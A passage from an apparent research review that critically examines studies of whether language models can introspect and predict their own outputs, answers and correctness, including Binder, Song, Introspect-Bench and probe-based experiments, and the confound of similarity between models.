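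Fine-tuning a model to take risks may also store the fact "I am risk-seeking". The model's self-report would then be accurate, but it wouldn't change if the model stopped taking risks. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who correctly guesses that they are using the availability heuristic because they have read *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, not because they noticed themselves using it. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

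Morris and Plunkett set aside Binder and colleagues' work because they class it as testing a model's existing features without an intervention. That is true of the main comparison, but the behaviour-change experiment does intervene. It is therefore open to the objection that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude's answers could have changed GPT-4o's behaviour and its forecasts separately.

How plausible this is depends on the property. For ethical stance, a model that has learned "I don't put money first" can predict most of its new choices between wealth-seeking and other options without considering each dilemma. No such fact would help it predict the second letter of the next country in an unfamiliar list, so for letters and first words, the model more likely works out its new answer when it makes the forecast. Even so, averaged over all properties, about 43% of the forecasts matched neither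 the old behaviour nor the new, so the forecasts are only loosely connected to the model's behaviour.

Naphade and colleagues found that training a model only on answers can also affect its predictions of those answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 general questions so that the first or second word of its answer would be one of 50 random labels. When they then asked it to predict that word, a task it had not seen in training, it had learned to name the right labels. They suggest that the model had come to associate the trained answer with questions about the prompt. But they also restricted its output to the 50 labels, so a model could have passed the first-word test by starting its ordinary answer instead of predicting it.

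*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured bypassing directly, in models reporting facts much simpler than behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned small models to report internal quantities, such as how strongly a given neuron responds to a given word. On new text, the reports correlated well with the true values. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running and asked for the report again.

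The reports were no better than chance for neurons in the later layers at words some distance before the question. The models had apparently learned to guess the value from the surrounding text. For some neurons in early layers, at words close to the question, the reports followed the overwritten values, with correlations as high as 0.86. When Tang and colleagues included overwritten values in the training, most of the guessing from text stopped.

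This result shows that ordinary fine-tuning, which Binder and colleagues also used, can produce accurate self-reports that don't depend on what they describe. It doesn't show that their models' self-reports work this way, because reporting a neuron's activation is a very different task from predicting the second letter of an output.

Self-prediction also complicates the idea of bypassing, because the model's ordinary answer never causes the forecast, and both come from the same weights. The important question is whether the forecast uses the computation that would have produced the answer. To find out, researchers would have to disturb only that computation while the model makes its forecast and see whether the forecast changes.

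Clean interventions are hard to find. Morris and Plunkett initially thought that only one experiment, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had ruled out bypassing. The experimenter added the representation of a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether Claude detected an injected thought. A commenter under the post objected that the injection might just push Claude towards talking about the concept, and that saying "yes" is a natural way to bring it up. The experimenter then changed the prompt so that Claude would talk about a concept whichever answer it gave, and got similar results. The commenter considered this decent evidence, but not conclusive.

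### Reading a thermometer

Some of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state to the report. The process can be indirect, and it can use the same kind of reasoning one would apply to someone else.

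Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the definition with two cases. In one, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Its description included brainstorming, picturing the animals on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. The model can't have read anything aloud, and they attribute the whole account to imitation of human writers. The account isn't introspection because there is no relevant causal link.

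In the other case, they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro about its sampling temperature. When they asked for an estimate, the model usually denied having a temperature. They got better results when they told it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH.

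Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection. The temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model's reasoning about that style leads to its report. They present the case as an illustration and make no claim about how often such reports are correct.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the lightweight definition of introspection is too permissive. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly, and a causal process links their body temperature to the answer, so the lightweight definition counts this as introspection, even though anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, also finds lightweight accounts too permissive.

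Song and colleagues propose instead that introspection is a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. The third party has no special knowledge of the situation. They argue on practical grounds that nobody gains anything by asking the model if an outside evaluator could learn the same thing with no more computation.

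They then tested the elephant case in two studies with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, they asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 responses per model.

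Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. The subject mattered less, but three of the four models reported a high temperature more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants. The models based their reports on how creative the sentence was, which depends on temperature but much more on being told to write something crazy.

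In the second study, Song and colleagues used the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They compared how well a model judged its own temperature right after writing a sentence with how well all four models judged that temperature when given the prompt and the finished sentence. The model that wrote the sentence did no better than the other models, and accuracy was around chance for all of them.

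The first study is convincing. The second is weaker evidence about privileged access than it might seem, because no model can have an advantage at a task that none can do. It is also odd to expect a model to identify its temperature, since the software applies it after the network has produced its probabilities, and the network can only infer it from the resulting text. By contrast, the network itself computes which country it is likely to name next. A model could easily fail to identify its temperature and still have privileged access to its next word.

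The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes the temperature result as a sign that what looks like introspection may be general reasoning about systems like the model. It concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Why not just run the model?

Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' work as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models. Their own definition of privileged access seems to imply otherwise, at least for short answers, although they don't draw this conclusion.

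Suppose someone wants to know the second letter of Llama's answer to a prompt. They could ask Llama what the second letter would be, which takes one forward pass and gets the right answer about half the time. Or they could give Llama the original prompt and look at the second letter of its answer. For a one-token answer, this also takes one forward pass, on a slightly shorter prompt, and at temperature 0 it is almost always right. A third party can therefore get the information more reliably with about the same amount of computation, so Llama's prediction doesn't qualify as introspection. Binder and colleagues admit that one could simply run the model, but they treat this as a limit on the usefulness of their tasks, not as a reason to doubt that the models introspect.

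The main assumption behind this inference is that the third party may run the target model. Song and colleagues appear to allow this, since one of their objections to the elephant case is that a third party could prompt the model and infer the temperature in the same way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes, about a different experiment, that a model's access can be privileged compared with that of an observer confined to a single conversation, but not compared with that of an observer who may sample the model's choices. If the third party can't run Llama, self-simulation could qualify again, provided that no other method works as well with as little computation.

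The definition also assumes that the answer can be predicted from a single run. At temperature 1, one run gives one sample, while a good forecast could give the whole distribution. In practice the forecasts didn't have this advantage, because Binder and colleagues had to sample each one 20 times to measure its distribution, and running the target 20 times would take about as much compute. Including the compute used for training would make self-prediction even less efficient by comparison, since the third party needs no training. The definition is also about internal states, and someone might object that the second letter of an output isn't one, in which case the definition doesn't apply to these experiments.

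When an answer is long, predicting a property of it can take much less computation than generating it. A third party might need hundreds of passes through the model to find out who did it in a detective story, while a correct forecast could take one. To count as introspection, the forecast would still have to beat every other method that uses little computation, including a small model trained on the target's earlier stories, and not just one rival language model. Forecasts of this kind could most easily meet the definition based on computation, but most models in Binder and colleagues' early experiments did no better on them than the mode baseline.

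The definition captures why anyone would want a model to introspect, which is to learn things that are hard to find out in other ways. It may still seem strange that the same mechanism could count as introspection for a long answer and not for a short one. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter requirement. The model must be able to recover the information because its internal states encode it, and an observer who knows all of the model's input and output text must not be able to recover it reliably. Taken literally, this rules out every behaviour property, since anyone with the output can compute it.

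### What each explanation predicts

None of these definitions settles how models predict their own outputs, and an advantage over one other model fits several explanations. These explanations differ more in what they predict for other experiments. Self-simulation and similarity are the hardest to tell apart, because a model that simulates itself will also predict any model that gives the same answers. The clearest evidence for a self-model would be a model forecasting its own long outputs more accurately than even a near-identical model could.

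| Explanation | Short outputs | Long outputs | Forecasts by a near-identical model | After the target's behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-simulation | Accurate, and better than forecasts by models that would answer differently | Accurate only for features that depend on the first few tokens | Nearly as good as the target's own, except where the two models' answers differ | Forecasts follow the new behaviour at once, even on new prompts |
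| Self-model | Accurate for broad tendencies such as ethical stance, but not for second letters | Accurate for broad features, such as whether a review is favourable | Worse than the target's own where the two models' tendencies differ | Forecasts describe the old behaviour until the self-model changes too |
| Similarity between models | Better than forecasts by dissimilar models | Any advantage shrinks as the other model becomes more similar | As good as the similarity between the models would suggest, with no extra advantage for the target | Forecasts follow the new behaviour, and a model that changed in the same way predicts it equally well |
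| General knowledge of AI assistants | Accurate where most assistants answer alike, with no advantage for the target | Accurate for typical features, with no advantage for the target | As good as the target's own | Forecasts stay the same, and get worse if the new behaviour is unusual for an assistant |

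## Untrained models, with and without a control for similarity

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned their models before comparing them, and their untrained models did little better than the mode baseline. Other researchers have relied on prompts alone, which avoids the worry that fine-tuning teaches a model facts about itself but makes similarity between models a bigger problem. A predictor that has seen no examples of the target's behaviour can use little besides general knowledge and what it would say itself, and what it would say is the right answer when it is predicting itself.

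### Early tests

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024, includes two tasks of this kind. In the first, a model predicts its output for a given prompt. In the second, it predicts which of two rules it would follow in a scenario that allows either. For example, a model given "2 becomes 4" could reasonably double the next number or add two to it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports, in its review of earlier work, that several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did somewhat well on the first task, but every model was only marginally better than chance on the second. The second result is more informative because a model can often guess its own next word by working out what any sensible model would write, but that doesn't help when two rules fit equally well.

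Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, notes that Chen and colleagues tried hypothetical questions on untrained models in 2023, with negative results. In Ackerman's own test, the Second Chance Game, models don't have to report anything. A model first answers a question. Ackerman then shows it the question again in a new conversation, without its answer, and tells it that the answer was wrong and to choose a different one. To be sure of giving a different answer, the model has to work out what it said the first time.

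Models also change their answers just because the wording changes. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, in which the prompt says the first answer was lost in transmission. The score is the increase over the neutral rate, divided by the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, it scores (50 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.375.

Many recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, by picking an option it finds implausible or by adding noise to its decision. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that none of these strategies could explain. When these models changed their answer, they tended to switch to the option they had originally ranked second.

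This is decent evidence that the GPT models take account of the answer they would give, but not that they have private information, because the game has no outside predictor. A similar model, if told that GPT-4o had got a question wrong, could also drop the option that looked best and choose the next one.

Newer models still make large mistakes about themselves. Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models, without extra training, on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, and found that they beat simple baselines by a limited margin. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for a programming problem would call one of a list of built-in functions, such as max(), but it did so in only one of five attempts. Even with so few attempts, a result this low would occur only about one time in 5,000 if the true rate were 92%. The model could reason in writing before giving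 its estimate, and it mentioned the alternative it went on to use in the other four attempts, but treated it as rare.

### Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues claim a stronger result for untrained models. Their set of tests, Introspect-Bench, is based on a formal definition of introspection as internally computing some function of the model's own policy. The policy, π(a | s), is the probability that the model outputs a after the prompt s. For example, if the function is "the third word of the most likely response", a model introspects when it computes that word without writing the first two. They also define introspection about a model's activations and its weights, but leave both for later work.

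Self-simulation meets this definition, and so would a self-model. The definition does not require outsiders to do worse, so the claim that models have privileged access depends entirely on comparisons between models.

The simplest task is predicting the k-th word. The appendix lists only k from 1 to 3, although the main description goes up to 10. A prediction must match the word exactly, apart from capitalization and punctuation. The prompt includes "The" as a sample answer to show the required format. Many responses begin with "The", so a model that copied the sample would sometimes predict the first word correctly.

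In another task, the model reads an ethical dilemma with two options, A and B. It predicts, without reasoning, how likely it would be to choose each option after reasoning step by step. In a separate conversation, it does the reasoning and states its probabilities. This is a rare test of predictions about something that follows a long stretch of text. But if reasoning seldom changes the model's choice, it could do well just by reporting its immediate preference. The appendix also contains a version of the ordinary prompt that tells the model to think carefully but output only the two probabilities. With that prompt, a model with no hidden reasoning could not reason before answering, so the task would compare two immediate answers.

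The score for this task is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If P stands for the probabilities after reasoning and Q for the predicted ones, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = P(A) ln[P(A)/Q(A)] + P(B) ln[P(B)/Q(B)].

The KL divergence is zero when the predicted and actual distributions match, and it grows quickly when the prediction gives a low probability to something likely. Suppose the model ends up at 80% for A and 20% for B. A prediction of 60% for A and 40% for B gives 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. A prediction of 20% for A and 80% for B gives about 0.83.

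In two tasks, the model has to identify the input from its own output. In one, it reads a text it wrote and picks which of three paraphrased prompts produced it. In the other, which resembles the party game Heads Up, it writes ten clues for a word and later guesses the word from those clues. Neither task tests self-knowledge very well, because anyone can read the text or the clues, and good clues for "apple" would work for almost any model.

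Naphade and colleagues ran these tests on models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021; a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if there were no real difference). They conclude that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies.

### What went into the average

The study has no similarity control, which matters more here than in Binder and colleagues' experiment because the predictors had no examples of the target's behaviour. The choice of dilemmas makes the problem worse. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas, collected probabilities from three judge models and kept the 196 on which the judges disagreed most. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were also among the models tested. On such dilemmas, a predictor that always gives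 its own answer will be right about itself and often wrong about others, so it would show an advantage in predicting itself even if it ignored whose choice it was asked to predict.

The way they combined the tasks is also open to question. They rescaled the scores on each task so that the best became 1 and the worst became 0, then averaged four tasks for each combination of predictor and target. As a result, a two-point difference on a task where all models score similarly can count as much as a forty-point difference on another. Lower KL divergence is better, so those scores also need to be reversed before averaging, but the published formula doesn't include that step.

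To remove differences in general skill, they took logarithms of the averages, subtracted each predictor's mean and each target's mean, and added back the overall mean. A small example, which leaves out the logarithms, shows what this does:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Predictor B | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Predictor A averages 0.55 and predictor B 0.35, while both targets average 0.45. After the subtraction, each model scores +0.05 for predicting itself and −0.05 for predicting the other. So B's self-prediction score is positive even though A predicts B better than B predicts itself. Taking logarithms first doesn't change the signs.

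Correcting for skill is reasonable, and Binder and colleagues did something similar by swapping the roles of their models. A positive score after this correction means that a model predicts itself better than its general skill and predictability would suggest. Similarity alone would have that effect, so a positive score doesn't mean that the model has more information about itself than others have.

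Controlling for similarity on the k-th word task wouldn't have needed new experiments. For each pair of models, one can count how often their ordinary answers have the same k-th word, then see whether a model predicts itself better than expected from that overlap. The eleven models listed in the appendix include three from OpenAI and three from Google, so some comparisons would have been between closely related models.

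### Random labels and attention

This objection applies less to the experiment in which Qwen3-8B learned random labels, because neither general knowledge of AI assistants nor a resemblance to other models would help it predict the labels. But the experiment doesn't show that the information is private, because a second model fine-tuned on the same answers would presumably learn the labels too.

Naphade and colleagues also propose that introspection works through "attention diffusion". Attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens, with weights that determine how much it takes from each. In attention diffusion, these weights spread over more of the text instead of concentrating on a few tokens. To test whether this was a cause or a side effect, they swapped attention patterns between runs. The swap accounted for 23.9% of the shift they were trying to explain.

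That suggests attention plays some part, but more than three-quarters of the shift must have other causes. It's also unclear how the change in attention relates to the self. A network would probably distribute its attention differently for any question about a prompt than for the prompt alone. Repeating the measurement with questions about another model's answer would show whether the pattern is specific to self-prediction.

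### Stated preferences and probabilities

Song and colleagues designed their study of language knowledge around the problem of similarity, asking whether a model's answers to questions about language match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. This requirement differs from the one based on computation that they proposed in later work.

They measure each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The Direct measure comes from the probabilities that the network assigns to the sentences:

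ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The Meta measure comes from asking. The model reads both sentences, labelled 1 and 2, and the researchers compare the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Models often favour one label whatever it stands for, so the researchers ask twice, with S₁ first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂, and take the average:

ΔMeta = ½ {[log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)] + [log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)]}.

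For example, S₁ could be "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and S₂ the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". If their log probabilities are −30 and −33, ΔDirect is 3, so the model is about 20 times as likely to produce the grammatical sentence. If the model, when asked, gives "1" a probability of 80% and "2" 20% in the first order, and "1" 40% and "2" 60% in the reversed order, ΔMeta is ½ (ln 4 + ln 1.5), or about 0.9. Both measures favour the grammatical sentence, but ΔDirect does so more strongly.

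One pair of sentences shows little, because almost any competent model prefers "are". So Song and colleagues calculate the correlation between model A's stated preferences and model B's probabilities over many sentence pairs. They do this for every combination of models, including the case where A and B are the same. If a model can introspect about its language, its stated preferences should correlate more strongly with its own probabilities than with those of a very similar model.

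The 21 open models ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Some were base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, was especially useful because its 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models each came in several variants that differed only in their random seed.

The first experiment used 1,048 sentence pairs from a standard grammar test and from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. For the main analysis, Song and colleagues kept the 294 contested pairs, on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since easy pairs leave no room for a model to stand out. The second experiment used word prediction, which is closer to Binder and colleagues' task. Models chose between two ways to finish a text, in four sets of 1,000 items:

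- sentences from Wikipedia, such as one about Van Gogh proposing "marriage" or "fielder"
- news published after most of the models' training data ended
- nonsense made by replacing each word in the news sentences with another of the same part of speech
- random sequences of words

The items in the last two sets have no correct answer, so if a model's stated preference matches its probabilities on them, the reason can't be that both match the truth.

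### No sign of a same-model effect

All 21 models judged grammar better than chance by both methods, so they evidently understood the questions. But the two methods often disagreed. On the contested pairs, the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model. At 0.25, one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

Song and colleagues then looked for an advantage that similarity couldn't explain. They measured the similarity of two models by the correlation between their Direct scores, which requires no prompting. They used a regression to predict how well A's stated preferences match B's probabilities, based on this similarity and the models' relationship: the same model, a seed variant, a base or instruction-tuned version, the same family, or none of these. A same-model effect would give the other four types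 negative coefficients, because those pairs would match less well than their similarity predicts.

The coefficients for the contested pairs were all small and positive. The regression predicts a match of 0.032 + 0.103 × 1 = 0.135 for a model paired with itself, since its similarity to itself is 1. For an unrelated model with a similarity of, say, 0.5, it predicts 0.032 + 0.103 × 0.5 + 0.050 = 0.134. The coefficients for seed variants and for base and instruction-tuned versions were not significant. The coefficients for other models in the same family and for unrelated models were significant, which would mean that models match themselves slightly less well than their similarity predicts.

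I​t would be odd if models really were worse at reporting their own preferences, and the regression itself may be responsible.

Every model has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, so the estimate depends on extending a straight line from the other pairs. Song and colleagues note that the relationship seems to come mostly from dissimilar models. If it flattens out among similar ones, the line's prediction at 1 will be too high, and the models will seem to fall short of it.

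The comparison among OLMo models avoids this problem because it doesn't need the line. It tests only whether a model's stated preferences match its own probabilities better than they match those of its siblings and of OLMo models of the other size.

| Items | Correlation with other OLMo models | Extra correlation with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Contested sentence pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| All sentence pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
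| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. Even if they were real, they would be too small to matter.

### Whether a near-identical model hides the effect

Comparing a model with a sibling may be too strict a test. The main text describes the OLMo seed variants as different random initialisations, but according to the appendix they saw the same data in a different order and the final model averages their weights. Averaging weights usually works only for networks that have shared much of their training, so the variants are probably closer to copies than to models trained separately from scratch. The similarity between variants' Direct scores was not significantly lower than a model's similarity to itself.

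Even a model that simulated itself perfectly would therefore predict its sibling's preferences almost as well as its own, so the test would show no same-model effect. The effect could appear only on items where siblings disagree. Song and colleagues chose the contested pairs by disagreement among all the models, so siblings could still agree on most of them.

So the sibling comparison can rule out a large amount of information private to one particular network, but not self-simulation. Less similar models are more useful for testing that. Models from the same family had significantly different probabilities, so if a model were simulating itself, its stated preferences should have matched its own probabilities noticeably better than its relatives' probabilities. They didn't in the simplest analysis, which compared the types of relationship without adjusting for similarity. Only the probabilities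 of unrelated models matched the stated preferences significantly worse than the model's own did, by 0.03.

The low correlations support the same conclusion. On nonsense and random words, a stated preference can reflect little except the model's own inclinations, and the OLMo models' answers barely followed them. These models report their own probabilities poorly, in addition to lacking an advantage over their siblings.

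### Were the models asked about themselves?

Most of the prompts didn't ask a model about itself. Of the eight grammar prompts, five asked which sentence was better, grammatical or acceptable in English, and three asked what the model would produce. Two of the six word-prediction prompts asked about the model. The main results average over all the prompts, so an effect that appeared only in prompts about the model would look smaller.

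A model can judge grammar well without agreeing with its own probabilities. Song and colleagues found that when models with 70 billion parameters or more were asked about grammar, their answers were more accurate than judgments based on their probabilities. So the answers must differ from the probabilities on some sentences, and this makes the answers worse reports about the model, even though they are more accurate about English.

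*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found a larger gap of this kind, using 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is stressed. For example, if a pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" is right, but stressing "DRINKS" instead is wrong. All 17 models tested gave the higher probability to the right sentence more often than chance. But when Pasternak asked the largest Gemma 4 model to choose between the two sentences, it chose the right one up to 95.3% of the time, far more often than it gave that sentence the higher probability.

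Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely put words in capitals or bold without a reason, so the marking lowers the probability of both sentences and makes comparing them noisier. To test this, Pasternak marked the stressed word with random strings of symbols, which models are even less likely to produce. Accuracy based on probabilities then fell more than accuracy on the direct choice.

Pasternak suggests that prompting tests something like comprehension, while probabilities test something like production, so the two measures can disagree without either being faulty. This distinction doesn't show that models introspect when they judge sentences, and Pasternak accepts that they may not. But it makes the study by Song and colleagues a less direct test of self-prediction than it first appears, because "Which sentence is better?" is a different question from "Which sentence would you write?",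 and a model may have no reason to simulate itself to answer the first.

### Why the studies disagree

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the results of Binder and colleagues alongside those of Song and colleagues and calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Song and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models' advantage is a case of models being better at predicting models similar to themselves. That is a plausible reading of Binder and colleagues' results, but it can't be inferred from the 21 models alone, because the two studies used different tasks and only one involved fine-tuning.

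Song and colleagues suggest the lack of fine-tuning as one possible reason for the difference. Training may teach a model to use information that it has but doesn't normally use when asked about its behaviour. This fits Binder and colleagues' results, since their models predicted themselves poorly before training. If this is right, the null result is evidence of what models do by default, but only weak evidence of what they could learn to do.

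Fine-tuning can't explain the Introspect-Bench result, because untrained models did show an advantage there. Model size might explain the difference. Most of the 21 models had fewer than 70 billion parameters, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might behave differently. They repeated their regression with only the models of 70 billion parameters or more and again found no evidence of introspection. But this subset is too small to say much about large models, and its results are less uniform than those for the full set. On the contested sentence pairs, the coefficients for related and unrelated models became slightly negative, as expected if models introspect, but were far from significant. On Wikipedia sentences, they were positive and significant.

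The Introspect-Bench advantage could instead come from similarity. This seems more likely, at least for the dilemmas, where the selection favoured questions on which models disagree. The k-th word task is harder to judge. To predict the fifth word of its own answer, a model needs to get the preceding words roughly right, and a larger model may manage this in a single pass when a smaller one can't. That would be self-simulation, and it would give the model an advantage over any model that phrases its answers differently.

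Evidence from other kinds of question also favours similarity or general knowledge over private information. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compared five untrained predictors on five target models and found that models were not consistently better than other models at predicting whether their own answers were correct. Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a target's general tendencies at least as well as the target's answers about itself, even among frontier models.

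## Predicting whether one's own answer will be correct

Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model. An outsider has to know something about Llama to predict the second letter of its answer, but can predict that Llama will get Charles Darwin's birth year right and a minor actor's wrong just by knowing that Darwin is more famous. A model can therefore predict its own success fairly well without knowing anything particular about itself, and other models can often predict it equally well.

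### How shared difficulty can look like self-knowledge

Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Every model gets 90 of the easy questions and 30 of the hard ones right, but which ones it gets right is a matter of luck and differs from model to model. A predictor that can only tell easy questions from hard ones forecasts a 90% chance of a correct answer for each easy question and a 30% chance for each hard one. Its calibration is perfect because these forecasts match the model's accuracy on each group.

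The predictor also does well on the usual measure of how well forecasts separate right answers from wrong ones, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random question the model gets right has a higher forecast than a random question it gets wrong, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Here 90 of the 120 right answers are to easy questions, and 70 of the 80 wrong answers are to hard ones, so

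AUROC = (90/120 × 70/80) + ½ (90/120 × 10/80 + 30/120 × 70/80) ≈ 0.81.

If we take two such models, A and B, and keep only the questions that exactly one of them gets right, there are on average 60 questions, 18 easy and 42 hard, and each model gets half of each kind right. The average forecast is 48% both for the questions only A gets right and for those only B gets right. The AUROC falls to 0.5 because the predictor uses no information specific to either model.

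### Training a model to predict what it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were right, they included the question in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know", so the ideal prediction for that question was about 67%. They added an output to the network, called a value head, that produces this probability instead of a next token, and fine-tuned the whole network on the labels.

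Strictly speaking, P(IK) is the chance that a model will answer correctly, which doesn't always reflect knowledge. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three-quarters of the time if it picked at random.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, learned to predict well whether it would answer trivia questions correctly, and this ability partly carried over to other tasks. The scores below are AUROCs. The broader training covered the first four kinds of task but not the word problems.

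| Test questions | After training on trivia only | After broader training |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration carried over less well to other tasks, where the model trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident. The forecasts did change appropriately with new information. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

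A model trained to predict its own success might only be learning how hard questions are in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text, and trained each to predict whether it would answer trivia questions correctly. They then compared the predictions on 650 questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

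| | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

A predictor based only on question difficulty would not show this pattern, so the forecasts contain some information specific to each model. The effect is small, at 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. Each model had also trained on its own record, so it could have learned from the labels that it was good at, say, geography, without any privileged access.

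In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained both models on the same labels. When the labels were about A, the two models predicted A's correctness equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. When the labels were about B, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. Averaged over the two targets, the self-prediction advantage is about 0.013. They called these results mixed but encouraging. The comparison is at least closer than the one between GPT-4o and Llama, since A and B differ only in their training text.

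### Reading likely correctness from the question alone

A network's internal state may contain information about its chances that the model doesn't report when asked. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for it in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token of a question and before it produced any answer. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to get right and for those it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other:

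w = μ(right) − μ(wrong).

A new question's score is how far its activations lie along the direction w. A simple classifier like this one, which takes activations as input, is called a probe. Researchers have also built probes that predict other features of a response before the model writes it, such as its length.

They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with an "assessor", a classifier that was given only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. On trivia, which both classifiers were trained on, the assessor did better for five of the six models. On new kinds of question, the probe usually did better. On questions about which country a city is in, the probe scored between 0.73 and 0.88, and the assessors scored between 0.66 and 0.71. None of the methods predicted success on maths word problems well.

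Stated confidence was often almost no help in predicting whether an answer was correct. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, while the probe on the same model's activations scored 0.80. A model's stated confidence can therefore fail to reflect information about correctness that is present in its activations.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations carry information about the model's own competence that the text of the question doesn't. But comparing the activations with a summary of the text is a weaker test than comparing them with another language model, which has also learned who is famous. The correct answers that scored highest for Mistral 7B included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which almost any language model would get right.

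### Questions on which models differ

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran the stricter comparison. To predict whether Gemma 2 9B will answer a question correctly, for example, they train one probe on Gemma's activations as it reads the question and another on Llama 3.1 8B's activations as it reads the same question. If Gemma's activations contain private information about whether it will be correct, the probe trained on them should predict better.

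They did this for Gemma, Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B, and added another outsider, an embedding model, which turns text into numerical summaries. Three of the datasets test factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

Across all questions, there was little sign that models had private information about whether they would answer correctly. Gemma was the only model whose own activations predicted its factual accuracy significantly better than any other model's activations did. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' accuracy, so Gemma seems to encode questions in a way that helps predict any model's success.

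However, any two of the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Llama's activations indicate that Llama knows the answer, Gemma probably knows it too, so an outside probe can use information private to Llama in place of information private to Gemma.

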